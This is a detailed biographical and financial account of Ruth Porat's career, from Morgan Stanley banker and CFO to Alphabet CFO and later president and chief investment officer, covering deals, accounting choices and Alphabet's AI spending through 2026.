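# Ruth Porat: career from Morgan Stanley to president and chief investment officer of Alphabet

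## Education and Wall Street career, to 2015

Ruth Porat is president and chief investment officer of Alphabet, a holding company that dates from 2015, and of Google, its largest subsidiary. She has held that post since September 2023, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Ruth Porat*. She was chief financial officer (CFO) of both companies from 2015 to 2024. She came to Google from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, where she had spent most of the previous 28 years, the last five as CFO.

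Porat earned a bachelor's degree in economics and international relations at Stanford, a master's in industrial relations at the London School of Economics, and, in 1987, an MBA at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. According to Holly Peterson's *Earn Your Luck*, she joined Morgan Stanley's mergers and acquisitions department that year, a few months before the October stock market crash. In her second year as an associate, a managing director told her without warning to lead a board presentation for a client that sold women's consumer goods. In *How Remarkable Women Lead*, she recalled being "petrified". The director replied, "Sink or swim. You're in. Go," according to American Banker's *#16 Ruth Porat*.

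In 1993 she followed Robert Greenhill, Morgan Stanley's president, to Smith Barney, a brokerage that mainly invested private clients' savings. The Jewish Women's Archive's *Ruth Porat* dates her return to 1996. She came to regret leaving Morgan Stanley, the Wall Street Journal's *Morgan Stanley's Porat* (2015) reported, though the move did no visible harm to her career. Within four years she was co-head of technology banking at Morgan Stanley and a leading adviser to internet companies.

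### The Amazon bond of February 2000

A technology banker helps technology companies raise money by advising them on whether to sell shares, bonds or a hybrid of the two, and on where, when and at what price to sell. The banker then assembles a group of banks, called underwriters, that buy the securities and resell them to investors for a fee. The best-known deal from Porat's years as a technology banker is a bond that Amazon sold in Europe.

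Amazon, then an online retailer about five years old, had sales of $1.64 billion in 1999 and a net loss of $720 million. It ended the year with about $706 million in cash and securities and $1.47 billion in long-term debt. Amazon collected from customers at once but paid suppliers about 90 days after delivery, so the suppliers were in effect financing its inventory. Warren Jenson, who had become CFO that September, worried that they would get nervous and demand earlier payment, which would use up Amazon's cash when new money was hardest to find. Porat advised him to look to European investors, according to Commoncog's *How Amazon Survived the Dotcom Bust*, a case study that follows the journalist Brad Stone's book *The Everything Store*.

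Amazon sold them a convertible bond, a loan that the holder can exchange for the borrower's shares at a price fixed in advance. The holder can convert and take the gain if the shares rise above that price, and otherwise collects interest and gets the money back at the end. In return for the option to convert, investors normally accept a lower interest rate than on an ordinary bond.

Amazon's *Prospectus Supplement* (2000) sets out the terms. The company borrowed €690 million for ten years at 6.875 percent, and buyers could convert their notes into shares at €104.947 each. The shares then traded at $76.125, or about €77, so they had to rise by 36 percent before conversion was profitable. Buyers also had some protection if the shares fell. In February 2001 and February 2002, the conversion price would drop to the recent average share price if that was lower, but never below €84.883. A €1,000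 note could therefore be converted into 9.5 shares at first and 11.8 at most. The terms were generous, and Amazon had little choice. Mutter's *Moody's Wary of New Amazon Offering* (2000) reports that the rating agency Moody's rated the issue Caa3, near the bottom of its scale, and called it "highly speculative".

Amazon (2000) announced the bond's price on 11 February. Morgan Stanley Dean Witter, as the bank was then called, led the underwriters, which also included Credit Suisse First Boston and Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette. Their fee was 2.5 percent, or €17.25 million, which left Amazon with €672.75 million. Commoncog gives the proceeds as $672 million, almost certainly the euro figure with the wrong currency sign. At the exchange rate in the prospectus, the bond raised about $681 million before the fee and $664 million after it.

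The sale closed on 16 February 2000. The Nasdaq, an index of mostly technology shares, peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March and then lost nearly 80 percent of its value by October 2002, according to AP's *Nasdaq reaches for dot-com peak* (2013). Commoncog holds that the deal would have failed had Amazon tried to close it three weeks later. That margin looks a little too short, since the index had still not peaked by then. The sharp fall came in mid-April, when the index lost a quarter of its value in five trading days, so a margin of two months, though still narrow, is easier to defend.

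Stone's larger claim is that without the bond Amazon would almost certainly have faced insolvency within a year. The company's accounts support this. Operations used $391 million in the first half of 2000, and Amazon held $908 million in cash and securities at the end of June, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2000). Without the bond the balance would have been roughly $240 million. That same month Ravi Suria, an analyst at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, predicted that Amazon would run out of cash within four quarters, and the shares lost a fifth of their value in one day. Suria raised the concern again the following February in *Revisiting Amazon's Liquidity Issues* (2001). He turned out to be wrong, partly because Jenson and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, toured the country to reassure suppliers, who did not ask for faster payment. Reassuring them would have been much harder with only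 $240 million in the bank. Amazon also could not easily have sold new shares, because their price had fallen by more than 80 percent in a year, as Bezos (2001) reported in *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders*.

It seems that no investor used the option to convert in the bond's first five years. In March 2005 Amazon repaid €200 million of the bond at face value, leaving €490 million outstanding (Amazon, 2005). The two sums add up to the original €690 million.

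Porat seems to deserve only part of the credit for this. She gave the advice to go to Europe, according to Stone, and her bank led the sale. But Jenson insisted on raising the money, and neither of them could have known when the market would turn. Stone attributes Amazon's survival to "conviction, improvisation, and luck". His book is the main evidence for Porat's personal role, because the filings list the banks but no individual bankers.

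### Adviser to the government in 2008

After the dot-com crash, Porat shifted her work from technology companies to banks and insurers. She became vice chairman of investment banking in 2003 and worked on the 2004 spinoff of Genworth, General Electric's insurance arm. In 2006 Morgan Stanley made her head of its financial institutions group, a job she told Peterson she had expected to be "so boring". Through that job she became involved in the financial crisis two years later.

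She first became involved in the crisis through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies bought home loans from lenders, who could then lend again, and guaranteed payment to investors who bought bundles of the loans. Together they owned or guaranteed half of all American mortgages, according to CBS News' *Morgan Stanley To Help With Mortgage Mess*. According to ABA Journal's *U.S. Takeover of Mortgage Giants Followed Failed Talks at Davis Polk*, their executives played down the danger and bought more risky mortgages during the housing boom, then resisted raising enough capital to absorb the losses when house prices fell, and Congress had failed to tighten supervision.

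In July 2008 Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, called John Mack, Morgan Stanley's chief executive, to ask for help in deciding what to do with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The request was awkward because Morgan Stanley was already helping Freddie Mac raise capital. That work would have earned it at least $20 million, and business with Fannie Mae might have brought the total to $40 million, according to the journalist Patricia Sellers (2008), in *Morgan Stanley*. Mack gave up those fees to take the Treasury assignment, which paid at most $95,000. Morgan Stanley (2008) confirmed the assignment on 5 August.

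Porat and Robert Scully, a vice chairman who usually handled the bank's most complicated transactions, led a team of 39. One group worked out how much capital the two companies had and how much they needed, another sounded out holders of their shares and bonds, and a third dealt with regulation. The easiest solution was for the companies to raise capital themselves, and the team soon judged this untenable. Three options remained:

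- The government could buy shares in the companies. The advisers could not say how much would be enough, or whether the first injection would lead to a string of others, and they doubted that a shareholding would give the government sufficient control.
- Under receivership, the government would probably have ended up liquidating both companies.
- Under conservatorship, a regulator would take over temporarily and leave the companies' long-term future for the next administration to settle.

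Paulson announced conservatorship on 7 September. The companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, took control of management, and the Treasury committed to buying preferred stock from both if they needed capital, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Morgan Stanley in U.S. Treasury's Plan and Conservatorship for Fannie Mae* (2008). The government replaced the heads of both companies at once.

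Eight days later, on Monday 15 September, Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The next company in danger was American International Group (AIG), which the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* (2017) describes as one of the world's major insurers. An AIG business run from London had sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller promises to cover the buyer's loss if a borrower defaults. Banks bought them to move risk off their own books. As the mortgage securities behind the contracts lost value, AIG's trading partners could demand cash as collateral, and AIG was running out of cash. AIG's insurance subsidiaries had also lent bonds to other firms and put the cash they received in exchange into mortgage securities, and now they could not easily get that cash back. Porat's own accounts leave out this second problem.

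Porat has described the summons more than once. In Bloomberg News' *Banks seen at risk five years after Lehman collapse*, from September 2013, she recalls the message as "We worked on the wrong thing", with a request to return to Washington. In a speech to central bankers, *AI breakthroughs are transforming industries, from healthcare to finance*, Porat (2025) said that she had gone home on "the Sunday after the Lehman bankruptcy" and was called back to the New York Fed, the regional branch of the US central bank, where she learned that AIG would have no cash left by Wednesday. That Sunday must have been 14 September, hours before Lehman filed, because the Federal Reserve had already rescued AIG by the following weekend. The accounts differ on whether she was called to Washington or New York, but in both, people who had spent the summer working on the crisis had not foreseen this part of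 it.

Porat's team then advised the New York Fed on AIG. She later told Big Think that AIG was collapsing so fast she feared ordinary companies across the country could lose access to cash. Government support for the insurer eventually reached $182 billion. In Wharton's *The 4 Lessons Ruth Porat Learned from the Financial Crisis*, Porat calls AIG the most frightening moment of the crisis and compares running a company without good risk data to driving with mud on the windshield, an image she later used in speeches about AI. She also likes to repeat something Paulson told her, which she quotes in Tech Diplomacy's *Crisis Coach*: governments need both the will and the means to act, but often no longer have the means by the time they find the will.

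Porat's own employer, Morgan Stanley, was also close to failing. Hedge funds that kept cash and securities there had seen others struggle to get their money out of Lehman, and in two weeks they withdrew more than $128 billion. Morgan Stanley sold a 20 percent stake, became a bank holding company supervised by the Federal Reserve, and borrowed $107.3 billion from the Fed on a single day.

### Chief financial officer of Morgan Stanley, 2010 to 2015

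Throughout the crisis, Porat was a banker advising clients, including the government. Morgan Stanley announced in December 2009 that she would become CFO, and she took over in January 2010, as James Gorman succeeded Mack as chief executive. Lewis Sachs, an adviser at the Treasury, told the Wall Street Journal that he was disappointed by the move because he had valued her as a banker outsiders could call on.

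At a conference that autumn, covered in Knowledge at Wharton's *Morgan Stanley's Newly Named CFO Recalls the Unfolding Crisis, and Sees Progress*, she had already named liquidity as the key lesson of the crisis. Liquidity is the cash, or assets it can quickly turn into cash, that a bank can use to meet withdrawals. A bank may own more than it owes and still fail within days if its creditors all want their money at once and its assets take months to sell. In 2008, more than half of Morgan Stanley's funding was short-term borrowing, which lenders could decline to renew almost overnight.

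In response, the bank doubled its equity (the shareholders' own money, which absorbs losses first) and its customer deposits, so it relied less on short-term loans. It rewrote its contracts with hedge funds to settle how much cash they could withdraw quickly. It also built up a reserve of cash and easily sold assets that Porat said was large enough by 2013 to get through a year of dysfunctional markets. She told Bloomberg News that the bank was aiming at "eradicating the notion of a weekend event", a collapse so quick that regulators have only a Saturday and Sunday to respond. Leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, fell from 38 at the end of 2007 to 14 in June 2013, though some of that drop came before she became chief financial officer, helped by a $6.9 billion capital increase in 2009.

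In September 2011 investors feared that Morgan Stanley was too exposed to the European debt crisis. The price of insurance against its default tripled, and its shares fell by almost half. According to Porat, the bank's liquidity reserve barely moved, it did not have to sell assets, and clients withdrew less than a tenth of what the bank had prepared for in the first month of a crisis. Bloomberg News accepted the figures but did not consider the episode a true test, because the European Central Bank ended the scare that December by promising banks as much cash as they needed.

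In June 2012 Moody's lowered Morgan Stanley's credit rating by two notches. A bank with a lower rating pays more to borrow and may have to hand more collateral to its trading partners. Deposits offered a way to depend less on ratings, and the largest source of new deposits was Smith Barney, Porat's employer from 1993 to 1996. Morgan Stanley had taken control of Smith Barney through a joint venture with Citigroup, and in June 2013 it bought the rest of Citigroup's share on terms the two banks had agreed the previous September. Fortune (2013) reported that Porat expected the purchase to help raise deposits from $82 billion to $138 billion over about two years. The purchase also gave the bank more of the steady fee income from managing clients' savings and made it less dependent on trading.

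Reducing leverage this much also reduces return on equity, which is a year's profit divided by the shareholders' money. A bank that earns half a percent on its assets makes a 19 percent return on equity when assets are 38 times equity, but only 7 percent when they are 14 times. Porat and Gorman therefore had to earn more on each dollar of assets to keep return on equity from falling, while giving up part of the trading business that had once produced the big profits.

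The bank was also less safe than its regulators wanted. In 2013 the Federal Reserve proposed that large banks hold at least $5 of equity for every $100 of assets. Morgan Stanley had $4.20 on that measure, which was stricter than the banks' own. This was the weakest figure among its peers, and Porat promised to reach the minimum within two years. The face value of the bank's derivatives, contracts such as the swaps that had brought down AIG, had grown by 20 percent in four years to $46.9 trillion, even though the bank was retreating from risk. Face value exaggerates the real risk, because many of the contracts cancel each other out.

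Morgan Stanley had clearly recovered by the time Porat left. It had shed billions of dollars in assets from its riskier businesses, passed the government's stress tests (simulations of how a bank would fare in a severe recession) and begun returning billions to shareholders, according to the Wall Street Journal. Gorman called her work "instrumental" in a farewell memo, though such memos usually contain praise. The strategy was his as much as hers, and regulators were pushing every large American bank in the same direction. Porat can be credited with more confidence for the bank's funding, because as CFO she was responsible for the deposits, the hedge fund contracts and the cash reserve.

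### The Treasury candidacy of 2013

In January 2013 the press reported that President Barack Obama was considering Porat for deputy secretary of the Treasury, the second-highest post in the department, which she had advised in 2008. American Banker's *No. 3 Ruth Porat, Morgan Stanley* mentions that she was on the president's list, and Fortune described her as reportedly a top candidate. She told White House officials that she did not want to go forward.

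Press reports gave two reasons: conditions at Morgan Stanley were improving, and Porat had seen how roughly Jack Lew was treated during his confirmation as Treasury secretary. The first reason fits the bank's situation that year, when it still had to complete the last part of its Smith Barney purchase and had not yet met the regulators' equity target. She stayed two more years, until Google announced in March 2015 that it had hired her as CFO.

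## Chief financial officer of Google and Alphabet, 2015 to 2024

### The hire and the first earnings call

In February 2015 Porat visited Bill Campbell, a longtime adviser to Google and Apple, to talk about a change of career. She told him that the one kind of job she did not want was another CFO post. Campbell suggested that she become CFO of Google. She had not known that the current CFO, Patrick Pichette, was leaving. Less than a month later she had an offer, according to *The Wall Street Veteran Who’s Helping Google Get Disciplined* (Rao, 2016). Google (2015) announced the hire on 24 March, and she started in late May.

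Google's offer was worth just over $70 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Google's new CFO gets $70 million for defecting from Morgan Stanley* (2015) lists $25 million in stock soon after her arrival, another $40 million in stock the next year, a $5 million signing bonus and a salary of $650,000. Morgan Stanley had paid her a higher salary, $1 million, but her total pay there in 2013 was $10.1 million. More than nine-tenths of the Google package was stock, so she, like the investors she had to win over, would gain from a higher share price.

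Investors complained that Google's costs were growing faster than its revenue. They blamed rapid hiring and "moonshots", Google's word for ambitious long shots such as self-driving cars and balloons that beam down internet access. They could do little because the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had voting control. The analyst Colin Gillis described some investors' attitude as "They spend like crazy and I have zero recourse", in *Google's 2Q signals new era of austerity with new CFO* (2015). Earnings had missed analysts' estimates for six quarters in a row. Investors also wanted sales figures for individual businesses such as YouTube, according to a Bloomberg article quoted in *The Five Things Wall Street Wants From the New CFO at Google* (Treacy, 2015).

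Porat held her first earnings call at Google on 16 July 2015. She promised to use "the levers within our control" to slow expense growth and keep "tight governance" over long-term projects. The next day Google's shares rose 16 percent, adding $65.1 billion to the company's market value. Liedtke and Jay (2015) called it the biggest one-day gain in US history in *Google shareholders revel in record 1-day windfall of $65.1B*.

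Investors were mostly paying for results they expected later. Porat had arrived two-thirds of the way through the quarter, and expenses had still grown faster than revenue, by 13 percent against 11. Growth in operating expenses had also begun to slow under Pichette, from more than 30 percent in each of the last two quarters of 2014 to 21 percent in the first quarter of 2015.

### Alphabet and the Other Bets

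On Porat's first day, Page told her that her top priority would be to turn Google into a holding company. They announced Alphabet that August. According to Rao's more detailed account, the plan already existed when she arrived, although CNNMoney's *Google grows strong, even as big bets lost $3.6 billion last year* (2016) calls the new structure Porat's idea. She probably deserves credit for carrying out the reorganization and for the financial reporting that came with it.

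Until the end of 2015, Google published one set of results, which combined the losses of Nest, which made thermostats, and Google Fiber, which sold home internet access, with the profits from search advertising. Alphabet then began reporting two segments, Google and Other Bets. The Google segment included advertising, YouTube, Android and the cloud business. Other Bets held nearly everything else, including the life-sciences company Verily and the self-driving cars.

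In February 2016, Alphabet (2016) published its first full-year figures separating Google from Other Bets. In 2015 Google had an operating profit of $23.425 billion on revenue of $74.541 billion, a margin of 31 percent. Other Bets had an operating loss of $3.567 billion on revenue of $448 million. That loss equaled 15 percent of Google's profit, and after it and some central costs, Alphabet's overall margin was 26 percent. Investors could now see that the advertising business was more profitable than the old combined accounts suggested, and that Other Bets' losses had nearly doubled from $1.942 billion in 2014.

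The new accounts still reported Other Bets as a single line, so outsiders could not tell how much the self-driving cars lost and how much Google Fiber lost. Analysts had wanted YouTube figures in 2015, but Alphabet did not publish them until February 2020, when it reported $4.7 billion of YouTube advertising revenue for the previous quarter.

Porat's team met regularly with each of Alphabet's Other Bets to review its spending. These businesses also had to pay Alphabet for legal, personnel and public relations services, and Alphabet billed one of them $500,000 for a year of public relations. Some projects that had been given ten years or more now had to show a path to profit in half the time, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek article quoted by OSNews.

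Several projects did not survive, or shrank:

- **Google Fiber.** In October 2016 it halted its expansion and cut 9 percent of its staff, as Business Insider's *Google's CFO defended Alphabet's setbacks but struggled to justify its purpose* reported. It withdrew from eight planned markets, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Alphabet’s Big Bets Shift to Cloud, Away From Moonshots*.
- **Titan and Terra Bella.** Alphabet closed Titan, which built solar-powered drones, in 2016, and agreed in February 2017 to sell the satellite-imaging unit Terra Bella to Planet Labs, according to Fortune (2017).
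- **Boston Dynamics and Schaft.** SoftBank agreed to buy these two makers of walking robots in June 2017, as reported in Fortune's *SoftBank Will Buy 2 Robotics Businesses From Google Parent Alphabet* (2017).

Fiber had the largest effect on the accounts because laying cable is expensive. Other Bets' capital expenditure, the money spent on long-lived assets, fell from $324 million in the third quarter of 2016 to $77 million a year later, and Alphabet attributed the low figure mainly to Fiber's pause. In October 2016, Porat called such "course corrections" inevitable for a company that reaches for moonshots, according to Alphabet's *Q3 2016 Earnings Call* (2016).

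Many of the people affected thought her fiscal discipline was killing invention. Some called her "Ruthless Ruth". A former senior executive told Businessweek, "If Larry isn't excited about something, Ruth kills it." Tony Fadell, the founder of Nest, complained that a "fiscal-discipline era" had descended on everything and left soon afterwards. Three executives left the self-driving car unit the same summer. Eric Schmidt, Alphabet's chairman, defended her, saying, "Before she was there, we had lost discipline."

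Alphabet could easily afford the losses at Other Bets, which supported the critics in one respect. In the second quarter of 2016, Other Bets lost $859 million, while Alphabet generated $7 billion of free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. Rob Enderle, an independent analyst, thought the problem was that the projects were not succeeding, and that cost cutting did not address it.

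The later figures do not suggest that Porat underfunded the Other Bets as a group. They lost $3.6 billion again in 2016, and $2.026 billion in the last quarter of 2019 alone. The money went to fewer projects, above all to Waymo, the self-driving car business that became a separate company in December 2016. Verily raised $800 million from the Singaporean investor Temasek. The totals do not show whether any good small projects failed for lack of money, and most of the people who said this had happened were former executives speaking anonymously.

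### AI enters the accounts

Google changed direction while the number of Other Bets was shrinking. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive when Alphabet was created, announced the change in the annual founders' letter of April 2016, *This year’s Founders' Letter*. BuzzFeed News' *In His First "Founder's Letter," Sundar Pichai Charts Google's Future* quotes him: "We will move from mobile first to an AI first world." Google planned to use machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, in all its products. By January 2017 Pichai counted more than 350 launches that used it.

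Porat's job was to explain the cost. On the same January call she told investors that Google was investing significantly in "machine learning capabilities and next generation computing infrastructure" that would drive its growth over the longer term, according to Alphabet (2017). Google's own capital expenditure in the last quarter of 2016 was $2.888 billion, up from $1.787 billion a year before, as Alphabet reported. In her first year the company's total had fallen, from $10.96 billion in 2014 to $9.92 billion in 2015. It did not stay there for long, as Alphabet's annual reports show:

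| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 75.0 | 9.9 | 13% |
| 2016 | 90.3 | 10.2 | 11% |
| 2018 | 136.8 | 25.1 | 18% |
| 2020 | 182.5 | 22.3 | 12% |
| 2022 | 282.8 | 31.5 | 11% |
| 2023 | 307.4 | 32.3 | 10% |
| 2024 | 350.0 | 52.5 | 15% |

Alphabet's spending on long-lived assets more than tripled between 2015, the year Porat arrived, and 2023, but revenue grew faster, so this spending fell as a share of revenue. Much of the money had little to do with AI. The 2018 figure includes $2.4 billion for an office building in New York, and the data centers also served search, YouTube and cloud customers.

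The AI boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is hard to see in Alphabet's total capital spending for 2023, because the company spent more on servers but less on offices. The boom's effect is clear from the end of that year. In January 2024 Porat told analysts that the latest rise in capital spending reflected the company's expectations for AI, and that spending in 2024 would be notably higher than in 2023. In the first quarter of 2024 Alphabet spent $12 billion, almost twice as much as a year earlier.

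#### Where DeepMind's costs went

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, and after the reorganization Alphabet reported the laboratory's costs under Other Bets. From the first quarter of 2023 Alphabet moved them to a line for central costs that belong to no segment because, it said, DeepMind increasingly worked with all of its businesses. In April 2023 Alphabet merged the laboratory with Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group, and moved Brain's costs to the central line too.

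The reason is plausible, since a laboratory that builds models for search and cloud customers is no longer a side project. But the move also improved the segments' reported results. Alphabet originally reported a 2022 operating loss of $6.1 billion for Other Bets, which fell to $4.6 billion under the new method. The central line also included severance pay and other corporate charges, so investors could not work out what AI research cost. Porat had won them over in 2016 by separating experimental spending from the advertising business, but the company's most important research was now reported outside both segments.

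#### The longer life of servers

Alphabet spreads the expense of buying a server over the years it expects to use the machine, and each year's share is called depreciation. The company raised the assumed life of its servers from three years to four in 2021, and then to six in January 2023, when it also raised the assumed life of some network equipment from five years to six.

If the company buys $12 billion of servers, depreciation is $3 billion a year over four years or $2 billion a year over six. The six-year schedule therefore makes profit before tax $1 billion higher in each of the first four years and $2 billion lower in each of the last two, when the older four-year schedule would have left nothing to deduct. The total cost is $12 billion either way, and the cash leaves the company at the same time. But if the company buys more servers every year, the increase in profit from new servers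 can hide the later decrease from old ones for a long time.

Alphabet spread the remaining cost of equipment already in use over its longer remaining life. According to its annual report, the change cut depreciation in 2023 by $3.9 billion and raised net income by $3.0 billion. Operating income rose $9.5 billion that year, to $84.3 billion, so about two-fifths of the increase came from a change in an accounting estimate. Severance pay and charges for giving up office space cost the company about $3.9 billion that year, roughly offsetting the cut in depreciation.

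Critics object that six years is too long for AI hardware, because chips improve so quickly that old ones may stop justifying the cost of their electricity. The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming their hardware would last too long. Amazon had shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five at the start of that year, citing the faster pace of AI development.

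In its filing, Alphabet explained the change only by saying that it had assessed how long its equipment remained useful. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, later gave better evidence, saying that some of its tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for AI work, were still fully in use after seven or eight years. His statement supports the six-year figure for chips bought in the 2010s, but it is weaker evidence for the much larger purchases since 2023, because that equipment is not yet six years old.

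### The cuts of 2023 and 2024

Alphabet had 61,814 employees at the end of 2015 and 190,234 at the end of 2022, after adding almost 34,000 that year. On 20 January 2023 Pichai announced that the company would cut about 12,000 jobs, roughly 6 percent of its workforce. He said it had hired for a different economy from the one it now faced, and took responsibility for the decisions that had led to the cuts. He also said the cuts would help direct people and money to the company's priorities, including AI.

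Porat made the connection with AI more directly in April 2024, when she told her finance staff in a memo reported by CNBC that the department would be reorganized, with some jobs cut and others moved to cities including Bangalore and Mexico City. She described AI as a major shift in the technology on which the whole industry was built, and said that it required hard choices about how and where people worked. AI was probably not doing the finance department's work by then. The memo reads more as an argument for moving money from accountants to servers and engineers.

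At a staff meeting a few weeks later, employees asked whether the cuts would stop now that profits were so strong. Porat answered that costs had been growing faster than revenue and that "it's not sustainable" (Fortune, 2024). She accepted that leadership was partly responsible, and Pichai agreed. He told staff that total expenses would still grow that year, but more slowly, according to The Nightly's *Google employees question execs over ‘decline in morale’ after unexpected earnings blowout*. Investors had made the same complaint about costs in 2015, but this time the excessive growth had happened while Porat was CFO.

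Alphabet returned more money to shareholders during Porat's tenure. In October 2015 she announced a $5.1 billion share buyback, when the company held about $73 billion in cash and securities. On 25 April 2024 Alphabet announced its first dividend, 20 cents a share each quarter, and authorization to buy back another $70 billion of stock. With about 12.4 billion shares outstanding, the dividend would cost some $10 billion a year, less than the company's capital expenditure in the latest quarter alone. The shares rose about 10 percent the next day, and Alphabet's market value closed above $2 trillion for the first time.

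### How much was Porat's doing

Porat became president and chief investment officer in September 2023 but remained CFO until the end of July 2024. By then Alphabet's value had grown about fivefold, from $403 billion just before her first earnings call. Annual revenue had quadrupled, from $75 billion in 2015 to $307 billion in 2023.

Most of that growth came from elsewhere in the company. Mobile search and YouTube drove advertising growth, and revenue rose 41 percent in 2021 as people and advertisers moved online during the pandemic. Page planned the holding company, and Pichai led the turn to AI. A rising market also helped. The Nasdaq index roughly tripled between July 2015 and April 2024, and Microsoft's value rose about eightfold.

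Profit margins are a fairer measure of a finance chief. In *One Year In, Ruth Porat Remains Google's Financial Disciplinarian* (Rao, 2016), the analyst Mark Mahaney said that wider margins would be Porat's "next big challenge". Alphabet's operating margin was 26 percent in 2015 and still only 27 percent in 2023, though it reached 32 percent in 2024. Porat had told investors in January 2017 that she was managing "for dollars rather than margin targets". In dollars the result was excellent, since operating income more than quadrupled. But if Alphabet had controlled hiring in 2021 and 2022, it would probably have earned more, and would have had fewer people to dismiss in 2023.

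## President and chief investment officer: duties, AI spending and outside boards

### What the post covers

On 25 July 2023 Alphabet announced that Porat would take the new post of president and chief investment officer of Alphabet and Google. She started on 1 September and stayed on as CFO while the company looked for a successor (Pastis, 2023, *Alphabet's longest-serving CFO Ruth Porat promoted*). She held both jobs for eleven months, until Anat Ashkenazi, previously CFO of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, took over as CFO on 31 July 2024.

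The announcement also put Porat in charge of capital planning for 2024 and the years after. Capital expenditure rose by more than 60 percent in 2024, so she had a large part in the first big increase in spending for AI. The much larger increases came after Ashkenazi had taken over the budget.

Porat oversees Other Bets, the investment funds GV and CapitalG, Alphabet's other corporate investments, its real estate and workplaces, and "other Company infrastructure", according to the Economic Strategy Group's *Ruth Porat*. She also represents the company to governments and regulators and runs its philanthropy and its digital skills programs. She reports to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

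Some of these holdings have become very valuable. Waymo was worth $126 billion in February 2026 and was giving more than 500,000 driverless rides a week by June, according to Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026). Alphabet's stakes in other companies now affect its profits more than its own operations do. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) reported earnings of $9.11 a share for the second quarter of 2026. Operating income that quarter was $40.8 billion, or about $3.30 a share before tax, so investment gains must have supplied well over half of the profit. In the next quarter Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, a loss the analyst Luke Lango attributed to its stake in SpaceX. Neither the gains nor the loss is a good measure of Porat's judgment, since Google bought into SpaceX in January 2015, before she arrived.

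Porat's authority over AI is harder to establish. *Google's Ruth Porat takes a rosy view of AI's impact on communities* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that she leads decisions about its physical infrastructure. But Ashkenazi gives investors the spending forecasts and signs the accounts, Thomas Kurian runs the cloud business that sells the compute, and Google DeepMind builds the models. Pichai is in charge of all of them. Porat probably has the most influence over where data centers go and the terms on which governments and communities accept them, and much less over how many chips Google buys or what it trains on them.

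### The cost of AI in 2025 and 2026

Alphabet's capital expenditure rose to $91.4 billion in 2025. In the spring of 2026, the company expected to spend $180 billion to $190 billion that year, and in July it raised the forecast to $195 billion to $205 billion. It had spent $132 billion by the end of September. To reach the forecast, it must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter, more than it spent in all of 2024.

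The table shows how this spending overtook the cash coming in. The capital expenditure figures come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). The free cash flow figures for the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are calculated from Rijo's nine-month and twelve-month totals.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
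|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 27.9 | 24.6 |
| Q1 2026 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

Free cash flow had never been negative in a quarter since Alphabet's shares began trading in 2004. In the third quarter of 2026, capital expenditure was 40 percent of revenue, compared with 15 percent in 2024. That quarter's capital expenditure was $12 billion more than the operating income of Google Services, the segment that contains search and YouTube.

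Data centers caused only part of the shortfall. Operating income rose 30 percent in the third quarter, yet cash from operations fell 13 percent, because $17.4 billion went into items such as unpaid customer bills, taxes and inventory. Inventory alone grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months, probably because Alphabet now sells complete TPU systems and has to build them before customers pay. Without the $17.4 billion outflow, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8 billion. Some of that money should come back, but Alphabet also plans to increase capital expenditure "significantly" in 2027. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives an expected figure of $300 billion.

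The company has borrowed to cover the difference. Its long-term debt was about $98 billion at the end of June 2026, more than four times the figure a year earlier, according to Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*. It issued another $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter. If it repaid nothing that quarter, its debt is now close to $127 billion.

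Alphabet has also promised to make payments that do not yet count as debt. According to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), the company's quarterly filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights. Data center and energy leases that have not yet started come to another $130.5 billion. Alphabet has given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, so it may have to pay if the tenants cannot.

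### The share sale of June 2026

Alphabet (2026) announced on 1 June that it would sell $80 billion of stock. According to Semafor, it had not made an ordinary share sale since 2005. The plan had three parts:

- Banks would sell $30 billion to the public. Half would be common shares, and half would be preferred shares that turn into common shares in May 2029.
- Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett built, would buy $10 billion of common shares.
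- Alphabet would sell up to $40 billion more on the stock market, a little at a time, from the third quarter.

Strong demand led Alphabet to sell about $35 billion in the public offering instead of $30 billion, which brought the expected total to $85 billion. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) gives a total of $90 billion because it includes the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy.

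Alphabet's preferred shares will convert into common shares in 2029 whatever the share price is, so Alphabet will not have to repay the holders in cash. By contrast, investors in the Amazon bond that Porat's bank sold in 2000 could refuse to convert and get their money back after ten years.

About $30 billion of the sale relates to employees' taxes. Alphabet pays its staff partly in stock, and they owe income tax when they receive the shares. The company holds back some of the shares and pays the tax in cash. It now intends to raise the same amount by selling new shares. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* treats this as an administrative change and argues that the figure relevant to investors is $50 billion. That seems too low, because the change leaves Alphabet with about $30 billion more cash than it would otherwise have had, and existing shareholders with a smaller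 part of the company.

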